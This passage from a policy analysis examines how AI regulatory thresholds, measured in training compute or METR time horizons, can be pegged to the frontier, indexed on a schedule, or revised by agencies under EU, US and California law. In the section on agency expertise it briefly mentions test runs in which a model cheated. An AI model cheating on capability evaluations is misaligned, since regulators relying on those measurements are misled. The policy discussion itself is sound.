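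Hooker would replace the single number with an index that combines several measures of risk. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant challenges but misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds and misdescribes the laws that use them. They agree that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, since it predicts a model's training error, which roughly predicts its abilities, which roughly predict its risk. They think compute is good enough for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and note that the EU lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.

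That reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since tests can clear them, but much less well for dangerous models below it, because nobody is required to test them. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, and thought later improvements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of larger training runs. But gradual changes can add up, as in a hypothetical case where a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest known run. The table shows how long each filter would keep covering every model with that capability.

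| Filter | If efficiency improves 3-fold a year | If it improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 months | 11 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | 43 months | 26 months |

Distillation could shorten all four periods. The calculation favours a low filter with very light duties, so it counts against raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 if the threshold is meant to find models for testing. Erben and colleagues recommended the increase for a different purpose, to single out the most advanced models.

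A low filter would bring in more models than a regulator could test fully, so the regulator would need an inexpensive way to choose which ones get a full time-horizon test. Ordinary benchmark scores might be enough. Ho and colleagues' capability scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for a single science benchmark. The regulator could also check the scores of public models below the filter and investigate any that score unusually well for their reported compute. In the EU, the Commission could then designate those models individually, but only if it learned about them in time.

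## Thresholds pegged to the most capable models

A threshold pegged to the most capable models continues to cover only models near the top, however capable they become. This suits a law meant to monitor the leading developers, but not one meant to keep AI below a dangerous level of capability.

### The formula and the lag

If H_max is the longest measured horizon and k is the fraction written in the law, the threshold is:

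T = k × H_max

Setting a fraction of the frontier amounts to setting a delay. The threshold reaches today's longest horizon once the frontier has grown by a factor of 1/k, which takes log2(1/k) doublings. With a doubling time of D months, the lag is:

lag = D × log2(1/k)

A record-setting model therefore stays above the threshold for about that many months, after which its duties lapse.

| Fraction of the frontier | Threshold if the frontier is at 40 hours | Lag if D = 3.6 months | Lag if D = 7 months |
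|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 20 hours | 4 months | 7 months |
| One quarter | 10 hours | 7 months | 14 months |
| One tenth | 4 hours | 12 months | 23 months |
| One thirty-second | 1.25 hours | 18 months | 35 months |

A legislature could also write the lag into the law and cover any model at least as capable as the best model of a year earlier. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that rule would set the threshold at a tenth of the frontier, and at seven months, about 30% of it. This rule differs most from a threshold set at a fixed fraction of the frontier if progress stops. A threshold at a quarter of the frontier would stay where it was, and the law would cover every developer that caught up to that level. With a one-year lag, the threshold would rise to the frontier within a year, and the law would cover only models that matched or beat the record.

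Pegging a threshold to the most capable model cancels some measurement errors. If METR's human completion times were all too short by a factor of 2.3, every model's horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the same models would exceed a threshold set at a quarter of the top model's horizon. An error in the top model's horizon alone would still shift the threshold. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a quarter of its horizon could have been anything from 1.3 to 16.5 hours. The highest measurement also tends to be an overestimate. Basing the peg on the average of several leading models, or on a trend line through them, would reduce both problems.

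### How many models a peg covers

The best evidence on how many models a pegged threshold would cover comes from research on training compute. Kumar and Manning studied both fixed thresholds and what they call frontier-connected thresholds, which cover models whose training compute is within a certain factor of the largest training run so far. They forecast that about 7 new models a year would come within a factor of 3.2 of that run, about 15 within a factor of 10, and 21 to 22 within a factor of 32.

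| Distance from the largest training run | Models per year, 2020–2023 | Median forecasts, 2025–2028 | Span of the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 3.2 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 8 | 2 to 17 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 7 to 19 | 14 to 16 | 6 to 35 |
| Within a factor of 32 | 11 to 27 | 20 to 24 | 11 to 55 |

The medians hardly change from year to year, whereas the number of new models above the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP rises from about 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, calculated by subtracting each year's median total from the next. A regulator could plan its staffing around 15 models a year, but the intervals are wide enough that the actual number might be 6 or 35. Thirty-five models would be about one for each person in the Commission's current evaluation unit.

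The stability also follows partly from Kumar and Manning's assumption that the largest run's share of all training compute falls within the same range every year from 2025 to 2028. The largest run and the total therefore grow together, and the number of models close behind stays much the same. When they tested their method on past years, all the real counts fell within the 90% intervals, but for 2021 the median estimate was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the real number was 19.

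A compute peg covers more models when the largest training run stops growing, as their estimate for 2024 shows. They put that year's largest run at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-4o, slightly below Gemini Ultra's in 2023. The median count of models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 31, about twice the forecast for later years. The largest known run has not grown since Grok 4 in July 2025, so a compute peg might now cover well over 15 new models a year.

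Nobody appears to have made the same forecast for time horizons. Under Ho and colleagues' formulas, a threshold at a quarter of the longest horizon should cover roughly the same models as one at a tenth of the largest training run. The horizon threshold would also cover models from developers that reach long horizons with unusually little compute, which would increase the number of models covered.

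### The AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

Article 3(64) of the EU's AI Act already contains a non-numerical peg, defining high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Read literally, the peg has k equal to 1 and no lag, so a model would leave the category as soon as a clearly better one appeared. The definition gives no margin, unit or date for the comparison, which makes it hard to apply without the compute threshold in Article 51.

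Article 52 lets a developer show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. As the most advanced models improve, a developer whose model is just above that threshold can more easily argue that it no longer matches them. The moving definition could therefore correct some of the fixed threshold's excess coverage, though each model would need a separate argument.

Erben and colleagues also describe pegging the EU threshold to one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. That run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25, between the current 10^25 and the 10^26 that they recommended.

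An early draft of California's SB 1047 instead compared models with those of a fixed year. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes the May 2024 version, which covered any model expected to perform at least as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024". The required capability would therefore have stayed the same while the compute needed to reach it fell. Epoch AI's database contains no model released by the end of 2024 that was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so regulators would have had to estimate how well a hypothetical model would have performed.

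A law could still tie a threshold in hours to a model from a particular date, for example by covering every model that performs at least as well as a named model released in 2026. If METR later changed its tasks, it could retest the named model, and the threshold would keep its meaning even if the number of hours changed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The clearest attempt at an automatic peg is in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports, issued the rule in January 2025. It required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models (models whose weights the developer has not published).

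The threshold combined a fixed minimum with a peg:

1. The control applied only to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations.
2. The government would identify the most capable open-weight model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks.
3. It would estimate how many operations a developer needed to train an equally capable model.
4. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that would need no licence.

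In effect, the threshold was the higher of 10^26 and the compute needed to match the best open-weight model. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would judge which models were less powerful than the best open-weight one. A company could classify its own model using their published guidance or ask BIS to classify it.

BIS justified the peg by arguing that a hostile government or terrorist group has no reason to steal a closed model weaker than the strongest open-weight one, which anyone can obtain. The exemption would also spare developers some cost, but it had no effect at the time because BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no existing model of any kind met the threshold, and that the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models advanced.

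The rule's explanation compares capability, exempting closed models that are "less powerful" than the best open-weight model, but its legal text compares numbers of operations. The number needed for a given capability falls as methods improve. Suppose the best open-weight model took 4 × 10^26 operations, and a year later developers could match it with a third as many. A closed model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations might be weaker than the open one and still need a licence, if the limit is the number of operations needed with the latest methods rather than the number the open model took. A peg in hours would avoid this ambiguity because it compares the models' measured abilities directly.

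The rule also let developers train open-weight models further without bringing them under the control. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25% of the number needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. This allowance would have grown with the peg.

None of this came into use, and no regulator has ever had to calculate the peg. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule but withdrew that final rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, GAO decided that the announcement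 of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect at that point.

### Why a cap cannot follow the frontier

A cap pegged to the frontier rises as the capabilities it is meant to limit grow. If a legislature considered models with a 167-hour horizon too dangerous to release, the cap would still rise above 167 hours once the frontier had advanced far enough, even if no one had found that such models had become safe.

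Suppose the law bans the release of any model above half the longest horizon, H_max, and the best model on the market is at 40 hours. If H_max counts only released models, the cap is 20 hours and no new model can raise it, so it works as a fixed cap. If the law also removed existing models above the cap, H_max would fall to 20 hours or less, the cap would fall to 10 or less, and the process would repeat until almost no model was legal.

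Counting unreleased models has the opposite effect. A company could raise the cap on releases to 40 hours by building an 80-hour model in private. A developer that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to build the kind of system that worried the legislature.

A legislature could instead set the cap above the frontier, for example at one and a half times the longest released horizon. Each release at the limit would then raise the limit for the next one. Starting from 40 hours, the frontier would rise to 60, 90, 135 and 203 hours, passing 167 hours at the fourth step. If the law allowed only one step every six months, horizons could double no faster than about every ten months. This would limit the rate of growth and might give society useful time to adapt, but it would never prohibit any level of capability.

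For these reasons, a peg to the frontier works only as a trigger. The Diffusion Rule is consistent with this, even though BIS would have refused licences for most countries by default, because the rule limited where companies could send a model, not how capable it could be. BIS also pegged the threshold to what hostile groups could already download, so raising it would have given them little they lacked. That logic fails for a law meant to prevent harm from the models themselves, because if an open-weight model could help someone build a biological weapon, the same peg would relax the controls on closed models with that ability.

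### Planning for a moving threshold

Erben and colleagues warn that a threshold linked to the largest models may leave developers unsure which rules will apply to them. This uncertainty mainly affects developers behind the leader, because a record-setting model is always above a threshold set at a fraction of the record. Suppose the threshold is 10 hours today and a company expects to release a 25-hour model in six months. The company would be exempt if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, which would raise the threshold to 32 hours, but would have to comply if they doubled every seven months, which would raise it to only 18.

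This uncertainty is fairly mild because a pegged threshold normally only rises. A company that prepares to comply may waste some effort but will rarely face a duty it did not expect. The threshold could fall if a correction lowered the top model's measured horizon, but a law could prevent such a correction from adding duties to models already released.

Kumar and Manning's version of the peg makes planning easier still. The regulator would identify the largest model at the start of a three-month period and use it as the reference for every model trained in that period. With the frontier doubling every 3.6 months, a threshold that began at a quarter of the frontier would be at about a seventh of it by the end of the period, so the regulator would cover slightly more models than intended. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also publish projected ranges for future thresholds. These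 would not be binding, but would cover the two to six months that a training run typically takes.

### How leading developers could move the threshold

A pegged threshold also gives leading companies some control over a rule that applies to their competitors. Erben and colleagues warn that laboratories might time or shape their disclosures to influence the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a quarter of the longest horizon, and one company sells a 40-hour flagship model and a cheaper 12-hour model. The threshold is then 10 hours, so both models are covered. If the company announces a 60-hour model, the threshold rises to 15 hours and the cheaper model becomes exempt. If it does not disclose the 60-hour model, competitors' models between 10 and 15 hours remain covered.

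A company could also raise the threshold without a real advance by tuning a model to METR's tasks or giving it an unusually large computing budget during the test. Requiring a standard budget would help. So would using the second-best developer's longest horizon as the reference, because no single company could then raise the reference above the current record. If one developer were at 40 hours and another at 30, the reference would be 30. It would stay at 30 if the first developer reached 100 hours, and would rise only to 40 if the second reached 100 instead.

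A peg based on METR's chart would also miss unreleased models, because it would follow only the public frontier. If companies' private models are three months ahead and horizons double every 3.6 months, the true frontier is 1.8 times as high as the public one. The threshold would then be lower than the legislature intended and would cover more models. This is usually the safer error for a threshold that triggers legal duties, provided that those duties also apply to unreleased models. Otherwise the most capable systems would be outside the law until their developers released them.

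Including private models in H_max would require confidential reports, and the announced threshold would reveal the longest time horizon reported. If the law set k at one quarter and the regulator announced a threshold of 15 hours, every competitor would know that somebody had a 60-hour model. The regulator could round the number or delay the announcement, but either would make the peg less accurate. For most triggers, using only public models is probably good enough.

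### Dangerous models below the threshold

A pegged threshold rises with the frontier, so a model can fall below it without becoming less dangerous. If models become dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours and security tests are required only above a quarter of the frontier horizon, some dangerous models would no longer have to be tested once the frontier passed 160 hours. At the recent rate of growth, that would happen around June 2027.

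Erben and colleagues think the most critical weakness of a compute peg is that capable models built with better algorithms may fall below the threshold. A peg based on time horizons would cover those models at first, but they would still fall below it once the most capable models had advanced far enough.

Whether this matters depends on why the legislature wants to cover frontier models. Kumar and Manning ask whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold makes sense if the concern is novelty. *Legal Considerations* describes a type of definition that covers poorly understood models and drops them as regulators become familiar with their risks. The US Toxic Substances Control Act similarly requires a licence to manufacture any new chemical substance, meaning one that is not on a list that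 the Environmental Protection Agency maintains.

A peg only approximates this. The agency adds a chemical to its list by making a decision about that chemical, whereas a model's duties lapse under a pegged threshold after seven or fourteen months whether or not anyone has studied the model. A legislature could require the regulator to finish its evaluation before the duties lapse. It could also use a peg for some duties and a fixed number for others. For example, it could require yearly audits only for models above a quarter of the frontier time horizon, to keep the number of audits manageable, and security tests for every model above 40 hours.

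### Thresholds that rise on a schedule

A scheduled index rises by a formula written in advance, whatever the frontier does. If T0 is the starting threshold and the law assumes a doubling time of D_law, the threshold after t months is:

T(t) = T0 × 2^(t / D_law)

Developers can calculate the threshold for any future date, no company can influence it, and nobody has to measure the most capable models to apply it. The Diffusion Rule took a related approach by specifying how many advanced chips certain countries could buy from 2025 to 2027. BIS said this would provide predictability.

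The weakness is that the legislature has to guess the growth rate. If the true doubling time is D_true, the frontier moves relative to the threshold by a factor of:

error = 2^(t / D_true − t / D_law)

If the law assumes that time horizons double every seven months and they actually double every 3.6 months, the threshold is too low by a factor of three after one year, about nine after two and 29 after three. A legislature that had relied on METR's published trend in March 2025 would have made a mistake of about this size.

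As with steps dated in the statute, overestimating growth is a worse mistake for a trigger than underestimating it. Suppose the threshold starts at 10 hours and the frontier at 40. If the law assumes that time horizons double every seven months but they actually double every 3.6, the threshold reaches 108 hours after two years while the frontier reaches about 4,100, so the trigger covers models with time horizons as short as one thirty-eighth of the frontier. If the law assumes 3.6 months and the actual doubling time is seven, the threshold overtakes the frontier after about 15 months and the trigger no longer covers any model.

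A peg corrects these errors automatically, so a law could combine it with a published schedule. The regulator could reset the threshold to a quarter of the frontier once a year and let it rise on the schedule in between. Even with the wrong doubling time in the example, the error would never exceed a factor of about three before the next reset. Erben and colleagues would similarly set a compute threshold, reviewed every six months, high enough to anticipate a doubling of training compute between reviews. A time-horizon threshold reviewed that often would have to anticipate a tripling at the recent rate of growth.

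Indexing is much easier when the underlying quantity grows slowly, as with the US alternative minimum tax. Its thresholds are indexed to prices that the government already measures and that no single taxpayer can move. If Congress had instead assumed 2% inflation and the true rate had been 4%, the thresholds would be about 4% too low after two years. A comparable mistake about time horizons, assuming half the true growth rate, would make the threshold wrong by a factor of nine.

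Indexing a threshold does not help once its unit of measurement becomes obsolete. The US export limits on computers in the 1990s were set in millions of theoretical operations per second. *Legal Considerations* notes that this measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years. A threshold in hours could fail in the same way if models could complete every task that METR could afford to time. Somebody would then have to choose a new measure, because neither a peg nor a schedule would change the unit.

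## Thresholds revised by an agency

An agency must decide each time whether to revise its threshold, whereas a pegged or scheduled threshold moves automatically. Officials can therefore take account of things that no formula includes, such as a flaw in the tests or a new way to misuse a model. This works only if the agency makes these decisions about as fast as AI systems improve.

### The EU's delegated acts

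The European Commission can change the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold by a delegated act, which amends part of a law without the full legislative process. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the Commission supplement or amend only its "non-essential elements", and it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The essential choices stay with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

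A number that helps identify the most advanced models probably counts as non-essential, since the Act itself defines the category. A cap would be more open to challenge because it determines whether anyone may build a system at all, so a developer could argue that setting it is the essential decision.

Under Article 51(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for a review. The article also doesn't specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall, and its two examples of technological change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, favour opposite changes.

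The same power lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators, so it could probably make a time horizon one sign of high-impact capabilities without new legislation. Replacing the FLOP presumption with one based on hours would go further than amending a threshold, and a court might not accept it.

The procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Article 97*, has four steps:

1. The Commission prepares a draft and consults experts whom each member state has chosen.
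2. It adopts the act and notifies the Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Both have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three months.
4. The act enters into force if neither objects. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

Either the Parliament or the Council can block an act alone, but the treaty requires a majority of all members in the Parliament, including those who do not vote, and a qualified majority in the Council.

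The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 August 2024. It then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the term ends. Either can revoke the power at any time, though acts already in force would remain valid. At the recent rate, time horizons would double more than 16 times in one five-year term.

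Only the objection period has a set length. As a rough guess, drafting, consultation and translation would take another three to nine months, bringing the total for a revision to between six and 15 months. The table shows how much the frontier's time horizon would grow during these delays.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
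| 3 months (objection period alone) | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 15 months | 18-fold | 4.4-fold |

Suppose the Commission wants a trigger at half the frontier's horizon, finds the frontier at 40 hours and proposes 20. If the procedure takes 12 months and horizons double every 3.6 months, the frontier will be at about 400 hours when the trigger takes effect. The Commission could allow for this growth by proposing 200 hours, but if horizons doubled only every seven months, the frontier would be at about 130 hours and the trigger would cover no model. An agency therefore has to forecast growth, as a legislature writing a schedule does, though over a shorter period. Article 51(3) does not obviously rule out a single delegated act with several dated steps, which would save the Commission from repeating the procedure for each step.

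So far the longest delay has come before the procedure starts. The internal note on the Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, but no commitment to change it. According to LexisNexis, the first item on the list was a measure on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, but this work could help decide what the threshold should be. LexisNexis also notes that the Commission may choose its own timing where a law sets none, as with Article 51(3).

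Bertuzzi described the threshold as an early test of whether the Act can keep up with the market while staying predictable. Even if the Commission had adopted a delegated act on 1 December 2026, the objection period could have lasted until March 2027, or June with an extension.

### Rulemaking by a US federal agency

In the United States, an agency can set a threshold only if a statute gives it that power. It must usually follow the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from the public, responds to the significant ones and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later.

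Comment periods often last 30 to 60 days, but drafting, economic analysis and White House review can take much longer. The 16 federal rules that GAO examined in 2009 took about four years on average, and the fastest took about one. A rule that changes a single number should be among the faster ones. If it took four years, the frontier's horizon would grow about 10,000-fold at the recent rate and more than a hundredfold at the older rate. An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts interpret this exception narrowly.

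The Constitution also limits delegation by requiring Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only twice, both times in 1935. In June 2025 the Court upheld a law that lets the Federal Communications Commission set a charge on telephone companies, even though the law has no numerical ceiling.

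Two newer doctrines are more likely to cause trouble, and *Legal Considerations* identifies both as obstacles to rapid updating. Courts no longer apply *Chevron* deference, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A statute that merely told an agency to regulate "advanced AI" would give it a weak basis for setting a cap in hours. The basis would be much stronger if the statute expressly let the agency change a 40-hour threshold and explained the threshold's purpose.

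Stating a law's purpose also helps with legislators' fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond what they intended. Arnold and Bernardo propose a purpose clause that could, for example, let the agency extend the law "only to those models that represent the most advanced models to date" or to models that substantially increase a named risk. They also propose that the statute list the data and criteria for each revision and limit the range of possible changes.

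Limits on how much an agency can revise a threshold have to allow for fast growth if the threshold is in hours. At the recent rate of growth, an agency that could at most double the threshold once a year would fall behind the frontier by a factor of five every year.

### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes, so the thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue stay in force until the Legislature amends the statute.

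Under the review clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and governments, and match federal definitions where this fits the law's purposes. It should also prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them. A threshold in hours would do badly on simplicity and advance notice, because developers can measure a time horizon only after training. It might be easier to verify than a compute threshold, since an outside laboratory with access to the model can repeat the test.

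The first report does not appear to exist yet, though it is not overdue. The state's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists its due date but no filing. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department accepted public input only until June 2026. If the Legislature acted on the report in 2027, an ordinary statute would take effect on 1 January 2028, about 19 months after the input closed. In that time, time horizons would grow 39-fold at the recent rate and more than sixfold at the older one. An urgency statute could take effect sooner but would need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

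*SB 1047*, an earlier bill, would have required the Government Operations Agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations "to address opposition concerns". They also dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

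Winshell (2025) likewise reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Five months earlier, Arnold and Bernardo had predicted that California's AI bills would leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody championed them.

In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation supports the law's narrow scope but expects the fixed threshold to drift away from the capability it was meant to capture, so that the law will need amending "time and time again". The foundation assumes that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months, which is slower than most published estimates.

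The case for starting with recommendations is that nobody yet knows the right threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting too late can leave society exposed. It treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. That is a reasonable defence of a reporting duty, but it would be a poor defence of a cap, because the evidence might come only from an accident.

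California may be moving towards stronger powers. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published by the Governor of California, presented recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. A bill that followed in December would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can use for this work, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

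Quarterly changes would be far more frequent than anything in SB 53 or the AI Act. They are also less necessary under the bill than they would be for a threshold set in hours, because a cap on a share of computing power rises in absolute terms whenever a company buys more chips. The office could therefore adjust the share in response to danger rather than to keep up with the industry.

### Periodic review and continuous assessment

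A legislature also has to decide how often the agency reviews the threshold. Erben and colleagues compare regular reviews with continuous assessment by a standing expert body.

Regular reviews leave time for consultation and let companies plan around a known date. But companies can also time their projects and announcements to influence the outcome. If a major advance comes just after a review, the threshold can be wrong for months.

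A standing body can react at any time, and its staff build up expertise that a committee convened twice a year would lack. But it costs more to run, needs rules to keep it transparent and accountable, and may impose duties that developers did not expect. Companies can also influence it, for example by disclosing a capability they do not plan to release.

Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer the standing body because they think fast responses are worth the extra uncertainty. They propose two reviews a year, with the experts monitoring developments continuously and calling an extra review when needed. At each review, the regulator would look at how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. They also suggest an emergency procedure for sudden breakthroughs and a minimum period between ordinary changes.

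Frequent reviews achieve little if each change then takes a year to become law. If a revision takes L months to come into force and another replaces it R months later, the frontier's horizon grows by this factor between the original evidence and the replacement:

growth = 2^((L + R) / D)

| Arrangement | L | R | Growth if D = 3.6 months | Growth if D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly reviews, slow procedure | 12 | 12 | 100-fold | 11-fold |
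| Two reviews a year, slow procedure | 12 | 6 | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| Two reviews a year, faster procedure | 6 | 6 | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Quarterly changes, one month's delay | 1 | 3 | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold |

If the Commission held two reviews a year and the procedure took 12 months, it would start its next review before the last change had taken effect. Shortening the procedure by a month helps exactly as much as shortening the interval between changes by a month. For a trigger set in hours, only the quarterly arrangement stays reasonably close to the frontier if time horizons keep growing at the recent rate.

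A slow procedure is less of a problem for a cap tied to a danger, and matters mainly when new evidence shows that the cap is too high. A legislature could therefore let the agency lower a cap immediately but require the full procedure to raise it.

### US export limits on computers

The closest precedent for revising a threshold like this is the American limit on computer exports, which the government raised five times between 1999 and 2002. The limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under rules that took effect in January 1996, the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups, from close allies to embargoed states. The third group included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Companies selling to countries in that group needed a licence for any computer above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military, or above 7,000 if the buyer was civilian.

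Congress intervened after American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. A November 1997 law required companies to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to the third group, and officials had ten days to object. The president could raise this notification threshold only after sending Congress a report justifying the increase and waiting 180 days.

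| Date of rule or announcement | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian threshold at first stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years. Between July 1999 and January 2002 it rose 15-fold, doubling every 7.6 months on average. A determined government can therefore raise a threshold almost as fast as time horizons grew on METR's original seven-month doubling trend, but this is only half the pace METR measured in 2026.

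The congressional waiting period proved too long. The wait for the 6,500 level ended in January 2000, and the administration announced the next increase within weeks. That October, Congress shortened the period from 180 days to 60. At their recent growth rate, AI time horizons would roughly triple in 180 days and grow by about half in 60.

The administration could act this quickly partly because export rules are exempt from notice and comment. Rules issued under a domestic AI law would not normally have that exemption.

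GAO's audits found that the frequent changes were poorly justified. Its 1998 review of the 1996 rules found that officials had relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that computers at certain performance levels were too widely available to control. GAO thought the study gave too little evidence for this. The study also had not analysed how countries of concern might use the machines, or how that would affect national security.

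In December 2000, GAO concluded that the system was ineffective because foreign buyers could link many small computers to match a controlled one, and because MTOPS was no longer a good measure of performance. GAO recommended that the Defense Department bring in experts to look for alternatives. In 2002 it found that the president's report on the 190,000 level did not fully address the matters the 1997 law required, including military uses and the effect on national security.

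In practice, the threshold tracked the performance of the computers that American companies wanted to sell. That made some sense for exports, because a limit achieves little once buyers can get the same performance elsewhere. An agency that revised a safety cap this way would in effect peg it to the frontier.

The precedent also shows the limits of letting an agency change only the number. Congress had written MTOPS into the 1997 law, so officials could raise the figure but could not drop the unit from the notification rule on their own. The Commerce Department moved its export controls to a new measure in 2006, more than five years after GAO had called the old one outdated.

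### Expertise and speed against inaction and pressure

The main argument for an agency is that its staff can know far more about a technical subject than legislators can. *Legal Considerations* adds that agencies can write more detailed rules and update them more easily. These advantages matter particularly for time horizons, because someone has to judge whether a wide confidence interval is acceptable and how to treat runs in which a model cheated.

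These advantages depend on the agency having the staff and deciding to act. The US Treasury and the European Commission left their thresholds unchanged, but the Clinton administration repeatedly raised its export limit. One likely reason is that an outdated export limit reduced computer makers' sales, whereas an outdated reporting threshold mostly creates extra paperwork.

If that explanation is right, agencies will tend to neglect triggers and face strong pressure over caps. That would be a problem for a law based on hours, where the thresholds that need frequent increases are the triggers for the leading models.

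Regular reviews also give companies repeated chances to lobby. The risk is greatest if the agency depends on the leading developers for its information, since they know most about what their unreleased models can do. Legislatures are also vulnerable to lobbying, as the removal of the Attorney General's power from SB 53 shows. But an agency can weaken a rule with much less attention than a legislature attracts when it votes publicly to weaken a statute.

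Legal challenges probably slow down stricter thresholds more than looser ones. A company newly covered by a lower threshold has a reason to sue and can argue that the agency exceeded its powers. When an agency raises a threshold, the companies it exempts have no reason to sue, and members of the public may struggle to show that the change harms them enough for a court to hear the case. A legislature can partly correct for this by requiring the agency to always cover at least a minimum group, such as the five most capable developers.

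### When the agency does nothing

The law should also specify what happens if the agency never acts. The simplest default is to keep the old number. Executive Order 14110 set a placeholder of 10^26 FLOP, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own technical conditions. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order, so the placeholder applied throughout. SB 1047 had a similar fallback.

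The best default depends on whether the number is a trigger or a cap.

| Default if the agency does nothing | Trigger for the leading models | Cap tied to a danger |
|---|---|---|
| The old number stays | Covers more and more ordinary models | Ban continues |
| The number rises by a formula | Still covers mainly leading models if the formula is about right | More dangerous models gradually become legal |
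| The rule lapses | Regulator stops receiving information | Banned models become legal |

For a cap, the safest default is to keep the old number. Companies that want a higher one then have to persuade the agency that it would be safe. For a trigger, a formula can update the number, for example by resetting it each year to a quarter of the frontier time horizon, and the agency needs to act only if it disagrees with the result. An understaffed agency could then concentrate on unusual cases.

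A legislature can also set a deadline that courts can enforce. An EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a similar case over the AI threshold would be much harder to win. US courts can order an agency to take an overdue action, but generally only if the law specifically requires that action.

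Court cases are also very slow compared with AI development, and Sweden won its case two years after the deadline. A deadline therefore works best with a default that applies as soon as the agency misses it.

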